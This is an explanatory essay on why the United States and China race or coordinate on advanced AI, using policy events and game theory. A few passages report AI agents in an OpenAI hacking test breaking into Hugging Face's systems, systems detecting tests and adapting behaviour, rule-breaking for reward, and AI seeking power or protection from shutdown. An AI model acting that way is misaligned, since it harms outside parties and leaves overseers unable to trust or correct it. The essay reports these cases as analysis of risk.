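# Why states race or cooperate in developing advanced AI

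## What it means for states to race or to coordinate

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as reading, planning or writing computer programs. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable systems and improve them quickly. Governments take an interest because these systems can raise a country's output, strengthen its army and, if they go wrong, do harm across borders. Each government decides how fast it wants its own developers to go based partly on what it expects other governments to do. States race when they believe that being first matters and each speeds up because it expects the others to. They coordinate when they adjust their AI development to each other under some arrangement, which can be as limited as an emergency telephone line or as demanding as a joint halt.

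### The technology

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their successors. "General-purpose" means that one system can do tasks as different as drafting a contract, finding a flaw in a program and interpreting a satellite picture. This category is narrower than AI as American law defines it. Under *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, AI includes any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives that people have set. That definition covers spam filters, which states do not race to develop.

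Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the economically and militarily relevant mental work that people do. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it more loosely, as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A government that adopts the looser definition will think it is closer to AGI than one that adopts the stricter definition, which requires a system to be able to do the work of the engineers, analysts and staff officers on whom a state's wealth and power depend.

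Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains, but in the United States the word now has a second meaning. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and his officials now speak of "super intelligence", or SI. An American official who mentions an "SI incident" may therefore mean a failure in an ordinary present-day system. Researchers and company executives mostly keep the older sense, which refers to systems that do not yet exist. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it in a November essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, writing that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

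Compute is the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training means repeatedly adjusting a system's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's digest of an international scientific review, lists compute, better algorithms and better data as the causes of recent progress. It puts the largest training runs of 2025 at probably more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need roughly 3,200 years for a run of that size, and thirty thousand such chips running at full rate would need about 39 days. Governments find compute easier to count and withhold than algorithms or data, because an algorithm can be emailed across a border, while thirty thousand chips need a building, a large supply of electricity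 and a manufacturer willing to sell them.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in a way that they cannot stop or reverse. It differs from misuse, in which the danger comes from the person the system obeys, and from delegation, in which people hand over a decision but can take it back, as when a general lets software pick targets. Much of the worry concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University cautioned at a forum in Hong Kong that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. The damage could spread beyond the country whose company made the mistake,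 so a government has reason to care about its rival's safety as well as its own.

### The players

Most accounts of AI rivalry focus mainly on the United States and China. They usually describe the United States as the leader, meaning the state ahead in capability, and China as the laggard. In September 2026, Trump claimed that his country led "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). This is a politician's estimate of his own side's position, and it is unclear what the lead is in. A state can lead in models but lag in factories or in putting AI to use.

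It is unclear whether the United States and China want the same thing. CNAS considered four interpretations of Chinese policy and concluded that a messy mixture of all four fits best. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

Companies build most advanced AI, and governments depend on them for talent and technical knowledge. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary safety accord with the Trump administration. Nvidia mainly designs chips, while the others develop their own AI models. These companies compete with each other as well as with Chinese firms, so an American company would still fear its domestic rivals even if it did not fear Chinese ones.

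States without leading developers can host data centres, buy from one camp or the other and write rules for their own markets. A few supply something the leading states cannot easily replace. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company builds the machines that print them. All these states also bear the consequences of a race they did not enter, so they have an interest in restraint but little direct power to impose it.

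Treating "the United States" or "China" as one player is a simplification. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had to play down differences with the Commerce Secretary over chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Representative Yassamin Ansari was demanding a pause that the White House opposed. The simplification works well enough unless a state's response to a rival's move depends on which faction wins.

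### Telling a race from other competition

Two features distinguish a race from the ordinary competition between countries over cars, wheat or tourists. In a race, each side adjusts its speed in response to the other's, and there is a finish line, a point where arriving first brings an advantage that the other side cannot easily overcome.

In a full race, competitors respond to each other and there is a finish line that ends the contest. Ordinary economic competition meets both conditions poorly. A carmaker responds to customers and costs as well as to foreign rivals, and the maker of the second-best car still sells cars. An arms race meets the first condition, because one navy starts building a ship when the other does, but it usually fails the second, because no final ship ends the contest. Two laboratories looking for the same vaccine without knowing of each other have a finish line, but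 neither hurries because of the other.

American and Chinese conduct partly meets the first test. The Straits Times reports Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which is plainly a response to a rival. But much of the speed has other causes. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), attributes American leadership to the industry's talent and to the refusal to burden it with regulation, and praises the growth and investment that followed. Those motives would exist without China. Rivalry probably adds to the speed that profit and growth would produce anyway, and how much it adds matters because an agreement with Beijing could remove only that added speed.

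The second test is harder to settle. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a tolerable cost. It also warns that AGI might arrive neither at a distinct moment nor in a way that outsiders could observe, in which case states could not tell whether the race was over. Others expect the first state to pull away so fast that the rest never catch up. To predict behaviour, though, it is enough to know what leaders believe, because those who are convinced that there is a finish line will race towards it even if there is none.

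### What a government can do

A government has four broad options, which it can combine. It can speed up its developers with money, electricity, public contracts and light rules. It can also slow the other side, since a race is about relative position. The United States does this by limiting the chips China may buy, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the limits to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

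A state can regulate by letting private firms build under certain conditions. The American executive order praises light rules but also provides for a month of government access to advanced models before their release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The accord with the six companies is milder than the order. Its signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. China has rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, but no comprehensive AI law. In May it confirmed that it was speeding up work on one.

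A state can take control of its AI laboratories by owning them outright. It can also leave ownership unchanged and order what a company builds, for whom and with what security. Control determines who gives the instructions but not their content, so the state may then push the laboratories harder or shut them down.

A state can instead hold back by slowing or stopping its own developers. Ansari called for this when she urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But a state that holds back alone may lose its lead and still face the danger if its rival keeps going. This risk is the main reason to want some form of coordination.

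### Degrees of coordination

The mildest form of coordination is a promise to warn each other. In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House's account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Giving a warning is embarrassing and may reveal a secret, but it doesn't slow anyone's AI development. It still takes preparation. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said at the Hong Kong forum that the two sides still needed to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report. In December the channel's status was unclear, according to The Free Press Journal.

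Common testing standards go further. If both states test new models for the same dangers in the same way, each has some basis for judging the other's claim that a system is safe. Bessent has spoken of sharing "best practices" for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Sharing practices is less than a common standard, which would require both states to run the tests. To have much effect, the standard would also have to require them to delay any model that failed.

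Pacing means holding the speed of AI development to what safety work can keep up with. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for it in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Both later said their companies had slowed internal development, which Altman said had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei has since proposed that legislation include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The Chinese experts in Hong Kong objected. Gong wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful figures with a stake in the result. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gao's position is closer to Amodei's than the dispute suggests, since both men worry about systems that redesign themselves.

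A halt stops all development of some class of systems. It requires the most trust between states, because a state that complies while its rival cheats falls behind by as much as the rival advances. But inspectors have a clearer task under a halt than under pacing, because they look for any forbidden training run rather than judge whether a permitted one is going too fast.

In late 2026 the US and Chinese governments were competing and talking about risk, but neither had accepted a limit on development. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry responded coolly to the laboratory chiefs' call to slow down. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always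 Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. It concerns how armies use AI and does not limit how fast either side can develop it.

### The vocabulary of game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player is anyone who makes such a choice. A strategy is a player's plan of action, which in the simplest games is a single move. A payoff is a number that expresses how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about.

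Suppose a village has a large bakery and a small one. Without knowing the other's decision, each must decide whether to open on Sunday. The table gives each bakery's Sunday profit in dollars, with the large bakery's first.

| | Small bakery opens | Small bakery stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Large bakery opens | 400, −100 | 700, 0 |
| Large bakery stays closed | 0, 300 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other. The large bakery makes 400 by opening if the small one opens, and 700 if the small one stays closed. It makes nothing by staying closed, so opening is its best response in both cases. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant. The small bakery has no dominant strategy. Its best response is to open if the large one stays closed, for a profit of 300, and to stay closed if the large one opens, to avoid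 losing 100. Its owner can see from the table that the large bakery will open, and so keeps the small one closed.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. No other cell of the table has this property. If both bakeries opened, the small one would do better to close, and if the large one were closed, the large one would do better to open. An equilibrium need not be fair or good for anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium leaves both players worse off than another available outcome would. Some games have several equilibria. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and which side they settle on depends on what each expects the others to do.

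If the large bakery's staff now demand 800 dollars more for working on Sundays, its payoffs from opening fall to −400 and −100. It therefore stays closed whatever the small bakery does, and the small bakery opens and earns 300. The small bakery's own costs and profits are the same as before, but it behaves differently because its rival's payoffs have changed. A government that wants to predict a rival's conduct must likewise estimate what the rival stands to gain and lose. It has to guess from speeches, budgets and intelligence reports how much the rival values being first and how much it fears an accident, and it may also be unsure how much it values and fears these things itself.

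## What a state stands to gain and to lose by being first

The winner's advantage is how much better off a state is if it gets a technology first than if a rival does. It leaves out the possibility that nobody builds the technology, so a government can have a very large winner's advantage and still prefer that the technology never exist. Those who want the United States to race to AGI argue mostly about who will get it first, because they doubt that a future without AGI is possible.

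### The case for racing

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, that could produce a century's worth of military inventions in less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

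Aschenbrenner also cares who wins, because a dictator with a perfectly obedient robotic army and police would not have to fear a coup or uprising and could make his rule permanent. He says he favours democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants the system that survives to be one that can correct its errors.

He also argues that a large lead would improve safety, because a country two years ahead, rather than two months, could stop for six months at a dangerous moment to check its systems. He considers a treaty between close rivals too fragile, since either could secretly break out of it and gain an overwhelming advantage. He proposes that the United States pull clearly ahead and then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

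The US government's case is more commercial. Trump's epigraph to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments, says that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The White House's summary page adds that growth comes from using a technology, so the United States must lead in applying AI as well as in building it. A country that comes second in a contest over standards and markets loses sales and influence, which is less serious than the loss of independence that could follow in Aschenbrenner's contest. Chatham House, a London policy institute, sees the Chinese-American competition as mainly Aschenbrenner's kind of contest, for an advantage that rivals could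 not match, which makes losing an existential risk.

### The five premises

A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority great enough to let its holder dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They think AI development is a race only if the winner would gain such an advantage, because otherwise the losers could at least resist the winner together, and might eventually catch up.

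The first state to build AGI gains such an advantage only if five premises hold:

- Its AI capability turns quickly into military and economic power.
- AI that does AI research widens its lead.
- The laggard cannot copy or steal what the leader has.
- The leader controls its own system.
- The leader can use its lead before a rival retaliates.

A chain of five premises is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole chain has about a 33 percent chance. At 60 percent each, that falls to about 8 percent.

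### Turning capability into power

The coalition in the Gulf War already had its guided bombs and better tank sights in the field. A state whose AI system designs a better tank still has to build it, train its crew and work out how its army should use it.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) examines how long those steps take, using electricity as an example of a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, spreads into many uses and depends on changes in other technologies. Inventors produced the electric dynamo in 1871 and the steam turbine generator in 1884, but armed forces took decades to spread electricity through their communications, searchlights, submarines and gun controls. Civilian factories show why, since an owner who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine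 had its own motor.

Slow adoption does not necessarily help a state that is behind. Russia pioneered the use of electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for its forces to exploit electricity fully. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Jeffrey Ding applied the same test to China in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), his testimony to a US Senate committee. He found that China was far from being a scientific superpower when judged on its ability to spread technology as well as to invent it. If he is right, the United States has an advantage that does not depend on reaching AGI a few months early. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence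 Race* (2025) accordingly recommends that Washington prepare for a long effort to adopt AI instead of a short race to AGI.

Early adopters may also lose more to accidents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a state should count AI's benefits minus the losses from failures and disruption. Suppose the leader gains 100 a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents, while a more careful rival starts two years later, gains the same 100 a year, and loses only 10. Six years after the leader starts, each has accumulated 360, and from then on the rival is ahead. This assumes the leader does not use those six years to stop the rival from competing.

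Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because people had to redesign them, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligent engineers could do the redesigning and robots could do the building. He thinks economic growth could then reach tens of percent a year. At 20 percent a year, an economy grows to about six times its size in a decade. Chatham House cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.5 percent in total over ten years. Aschenbrenner assumes that AI will automate all labour, while Acemoglu does not. They disagree mainly about whether AI will remain a tool that people have to fit into their work or become a workforce that can make the necessary changes itself.

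CNAS stresses that even such a workforce would have to be worth its cost. Hacking probably comes closest to meeting the premise today, because software can attack through existing networks without anything being manufactured first. Missile defences and drone fleets would take longer, however good their designers were, because they have to be built.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A small lead could grow if AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to raise its systems by one level of capability. Each new level doubles the speed of its research, but the next level takes 50% more work than the last because the easy discoveries are gone. The second level then takes 9 months, the third under 7 and the seventh about 2. A rival that follows the same path six months later begins half a level behind. When the leader finishes the seventh level,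 the rival is more than two levels behind, though it still trails by only six months.

Now suppose that each step takes three times as much work as the last. The second step takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so a six-month lead covers less and less of each step. The lead widens only if research speeds up faster than its problems get harder.

Many researchers expect AI to greatly accelerate technological progress at some point. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI experts about what would follow once AI outperformed people at most tasks. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The respondents had nothing comparable to measure when they made this forecast. Rendall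 and colleagues think the early stages of AI improving itself are arguably visible already, because coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, now play a crucial part in AI engineering.

Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller amount. If writing code takes 40 percent of a project's time and agents reduce that to nothing, the project still takes 60 percent as long, so it goes at most about 1.7 times as fast. To get much beyond that, AI would also have to choose better experiments or make them run faster on the same chips. A company can therefore truthfully report that AI writes most of its code while its models improve only somewhat faster than before.

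Some evidence also counts against a widening lead. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, argue that extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Better algorithms might avoid this limit by getting more out of the same chips, but large algorithmic improvements may also become scarcer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard this as a key uncertainty. They also doubt that a lead of one capability level would be enough to dominate a rival. If the leader needs to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15, for example, self-improvement has to last a long time before the lead becomes decisive.

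### Copying and theft

A state that is behind has cheaper ways to catch up than repeating the leader's research. It can steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished system, or steal the ideas behind the training. It can also query a rival's public model many times and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five would withstand the most determined operations of a powerful state. They think no quick fix could raise the companies to level four within a few months. Aschenbrenner also considers security weak, writing that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories and that a spy could pass on the essential algorithms in a one-hour call. He expected key breakthroughs to leak within 12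 to 24 months unless security became much tighter. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can hardly check the forecast because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce a theft. CNAS takes the possibility of theft seriously enough to advise American policymakers to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first.

Theft greatly shortens a lead. If a rival can steal each new model three months after the leader finishes it, the lead of a year or more claimed by Trump shrinks to about three months. Public money spent on speeding up the leader then speeds up the rival too. This is why Aschenbrenner puts security at the centre of his programme, and anyone who accepts his case for racing should put securing laboratories ahead of speeding them up.

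A state that steals a model still needs chips to run it, engineers to improve it, and companies and armed forces that can use it. Russia could easily get electrical devices, but it lacked an electrical industry. AI may also help companies find and repair weaknesses in their defences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this, and think the outcome depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which nobody yet knows.

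### Control of one's own system

A state gains no advantage over others from a system it cannot direct. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. It is difficult because developers train a system by rewarding the behaviour they want, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. A system may also earn the reward in a way its developers did not foresee. Testing is of limited help because, as Rendall and colleagues note, leading systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

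In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite separate reports on the incident by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

These agents were far from superintelligent, but a leading developer failed to confine them, and they attacked an outside company. The incident counts against the assumption that whoever builds a system controls it, though it provides little evidence about how a much more capable system would behave.

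Faster self-improvement makes this premise less likely to hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the chance of losing control rises when each system quickly produces a stronger successor, because people have less time to examine each one. Assuming faster progress therefore doesn't make all five premises of the case for racing more likely, since it would widen the leader's lead but also make the leader less likely to stay in control.

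### Using the lead in time

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so dominating either would mean disarming it or making its weapons useless. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this with better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage them, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He cites an Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies intercepted 99 percent of 300 missiles. That is an excellent result against ordinary explosives, but if the three remaining missiles were nuclear, they could destroy three cities. The leading state would need a far better defence, and would have to be sure it worked before first using it.

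Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects a threatened state to find countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They are less sure, and compare people who speculate about the matter to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair reason to avoid confident predictions, but it supports neither side. The physical obstacles are easier to judge. Sensors, drones and interceptors take time to build, and in that time the rival can hide its weapons, build more or attack the leader's AI project.

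A leading state might still gain a great deal without disarming anyone. It could win trade disputes, gather better intelligence than its rival and prevail in a conventional war that did not turn nuclear. CNAS lists economic growth, influence over the world's information and new military capabilities among the ways AGI could shift power. These advantages are worth competing for, but a state can survive a rival gaining them. A government that expects to survive coming second should accept much less risk to come first than one that expects to be conquered if it loses.

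The premise about theft looks the weakest of the five at present, since even the leading advocate of racing thinks American laboratories do not meet it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude only that a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suppose, and they lower their estimate of the benefit of winning modestly. Much of their case against racing rests instead on its risks.

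### Loss of control, misuse and war

Loss of control could happen suddenly if a capable system had the wrong goal. Power, resources and protection from shutdown are useful for almost any goal, so the system might pursue them against its developers' wishes. Loss of control could also happen gradually, if competing firms and ministries handed more and more decisions to AI until people could no longer take back control, even though each system obeyed its user. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that solving alignment would remove only the sudden danger.

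Expert estimates do not give governments a single reliable figure for these dangers. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 percent of respondents to a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Those answers do not cover whether such AI would defeat human efforts to stop it. As a group, the respondents also gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Both figures predate the systems of 2026, and Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect AGI within a decade. In a 2023 review of the evidence on power-seeking AI, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk to humanity was large or that there was none.

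People could misuse superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's main example is North Korea, which the US government says has a biological weapons programme but limited ability to genetically engineer organisms. A stolen superintelligence could remove that limit. Terrorists might also obtain one if laboratories stay insecure. Being first does not protect a state from such misuse and may expose it more, since thieves have most to gain from the most advanced system. The winner's own leaders could also misuse it. Rendall and colleagues observe that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help an American dictator into power, which would harm citizens even though their country had won the race.

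War could start even if no one achieves superintelligence. If AI makes it easier to find submarines and missile launchers, each nuclear power has to worry that an attack could leave it unable to strike back. That worry, even if unfounded, may lead it to prepare its forces to launch sooner. AI also shortens the time for decisions and tempts governments to automate them, as the Soviet Union did for nuclear launches with its "dead hand" system. And because AI capability is harder to count than missiles, two governments could each conclude that they would win a war. They could fight one over Taiwan, because of its chip factories and China's claim to it.

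AI could reduce some of these dangers. Rendall and colleagues mention that it might monitor arms agreements, give leaders less emotional advice in a crisis, and bring growth that eases conflicts over resources. Any of these would help both sides, whichever one built the system.

### Who bears the harm

Conquest, political coercion and lost markets would harm only the state that loses the race, and the greater these harms are, the more a state wants to be first. An escaped superintelligence or an engineered plague would harm winner and loser alike. Shared harms like these give both states a reason to prefer that nobody builds the technology, but they do little to reduce the wish to be first if somebody is going to build it.

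Invented payoffs illustrate this. Suppose every state values winning at 100, losing at −100, a future in which nobody builds AGI at 0, and a catastrophe at −1,000, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, a state that builds AGI first has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. If its rival builds it first, the state's expected payoff is −280. The table gives this case and four others.

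| Assumption | State builds first | Rival builds first | Winner's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of catastrophe | 100 | −100 | 200 |
| 20% risk, whoever builds | −120 | −280 | 160 |
| 20% risk, smaller prize (50 for winning, −20 for losing) | −160 | −216 | 56 |
| 10% risk if the state builds, 30% if the rival does | −10 | −370 | 360 |
| 10% risk, whoever builds | −10 | −190 | 180 |

A 20 percent risk of catastrophe turns the prize of 100 into an expected loss of 120, so the state would much rather that nobody built AGI. But the winner's advantage falls only from 200 to 160, so a government that is convinced its rival will go ahead can believe every warning about AI and still want to be first. Doubts about a decisive advantage weaken that motive more, because with the smaller prize the winner's advantage drops to 56.

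The risk of shared harm gives a state a reason to race when it trusts its own developers more than its rival's. If it puts the risk at 10 percent from its own developers and 30 percent from the rival's, the winner's advantage rises to 360, well above its level with no risk. Aschenbrenner's appeal for a safe American lead follows this reasoning, but a Chinese government that considered American companies reckless would reach the same conclusion about itself. Both governments could be sincere, though at least one would be wrong about which side was safer.

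The last two rows also show a selfish reason to help a rival with safety. If shared methods cut the rival's risk from 30 to 10 percent, the state's prospects if it loses improve from −370 to −190, which halves its winner's advantage. A promise by the leader not to dominate the loser would have a similar effect on the rival, making second place less frightening, if the rival believed it.

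## Four games that rivals may be playing

Whether two states race depends on the winner's advantage, how much each state values a future in which both hold back, and how bad each expects a race to be. Game theorists sort such preferences into a few standard games. A policy that restrains a rival in one of these games can provoke it in another.

### The same choices with different payoffs

Suppose two states must each choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. The table lists the state's own payoff first.

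| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that races earns 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is therefore the dominant choice for both states, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. A promise from the rival to hold back doesn't change this, because a state that believed it would still gain by racing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI systems, includes an example about drones that kill without human confirmation. Two rival countries would stay roughly equal under a strict limit that both could verify, but either would gain a decisive advantage in the air by speeding up while the other kept to the limit.

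If the payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. A government might value racing alone less because it doubts that it could control the resulting system, or because it expects spies to steal it. Holding back is now the best response to a rival that holds back, since 3 beats 2, but racing is still the best response to a rival that races. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Its name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, which *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) applies to AI. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter who doubts the others goes after a rabbit.

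The payoffs determine how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. If it puts that probability at *q*, it expects 3*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so it should hold back when *q* is above one half. If being left behind were worth −5 instead of 0, it would need to be about 86 percent sure.

Babic and Wong think AI competition is a stag hunt because one country's use of a model does not stop another from using it, and because both sides gain from trade and from avoiding mistakes. This describes commercial AI better than military AI, because two countries can both use a good medical model but only one can have military superiority over the other.

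In the next game, the payoff from racing alone is 4 again, and the payoff from a joint race falls from 1 to −1. Racing is still the best response to a rival that holds back, but a state that expects its rival to race now prefers to give way, because its payoff is then 0 instead of −1. This is chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. In each of its two equilibria, one side races and the other gives way. Both want to be the one that races, so each tries to convince the other that it will race no matter what. The game fits states that expect a joint race to end in war or loss of control but think they could tolerate coming second.

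If racing alone is worth 2 and a joint race is worth −1, a state does better by holding back, no matter what its rival does. This game is called harmony, and the states need no agreement to avoid a race.

| Game | Racing alone | Joint restraint | Joint race | Left behind | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both race |
| Trust dilemma | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both hold back, or both race |
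| Chicken | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 | One races and the other gives way |
| Harmony | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | Both hold back |

The same statement can therefore have opposite effects. Trump's remark that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" might persuade China to give way if the two countries are playing chicken. In a trust dilemma it would give China a reason to race, and in a prisoner's dilemma it would change nothing, because China would race anyway.

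In all four games, both states prefer joint restraint to a joint race. If joint restraint were worth only 0.5 in the first table, both would race and neither would regret it, which game theorists call deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind. Before counting any risk of disaster, two players who develop unsafely expect 68 points for every 59 that two safe players expect. Joint safety is better once the accumulated risk of losing everything passes 1 − 59/68, or about 13 percent. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could stabilize relations between the great powers. If she is right, a joint race is less bad than most of these models assume, and deadlock is more likely.

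### The security dilemma

A state that arms to make itself safer can make its rival feel less safe. The rival then arms too, and both may end up in more danger, even though neither wanted to attack. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis analysed it in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

Later writers disagree about which game rivals are playing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gains by arming no matter what others do. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) cites the same article by Jervis but describes a trust dilemma, in which each side arms only out of fear of the other. Reassurance may be enough to prevent a race in a trust dilemma, but it is useless in a prisoner's dilemma because a state would gain by arming even if it did not fear its rivals.

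*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) summarises Jervis's point that the dilemma is worse when weapons for attack and defence look alike. AI is hard to classify as one or the other because a system that finds flaws in software helps a ministry both repair its own networks and break into someone else's. An outsider who sees a new data centre cannot tell which use the owner intends.

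In a trust dilemma, a mistaken belief can start a race between two states that would both rather not race. Suppose each state holds back only if it is at least 50 percent sure that the other will too, and China's confidence that the United States will hold back falls from 60 to 40 percent. China then races and the United States responds by racing, although neither state's payoffs have changed.

Rendall and colleagues fear something similar. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, because its leaders do not obviously talk or act that way in public, and because the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But they warn that China may feel forced to race if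 Americans keep acting on that story. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A Chinese planner could reasonably take that as evidence of American intentions.

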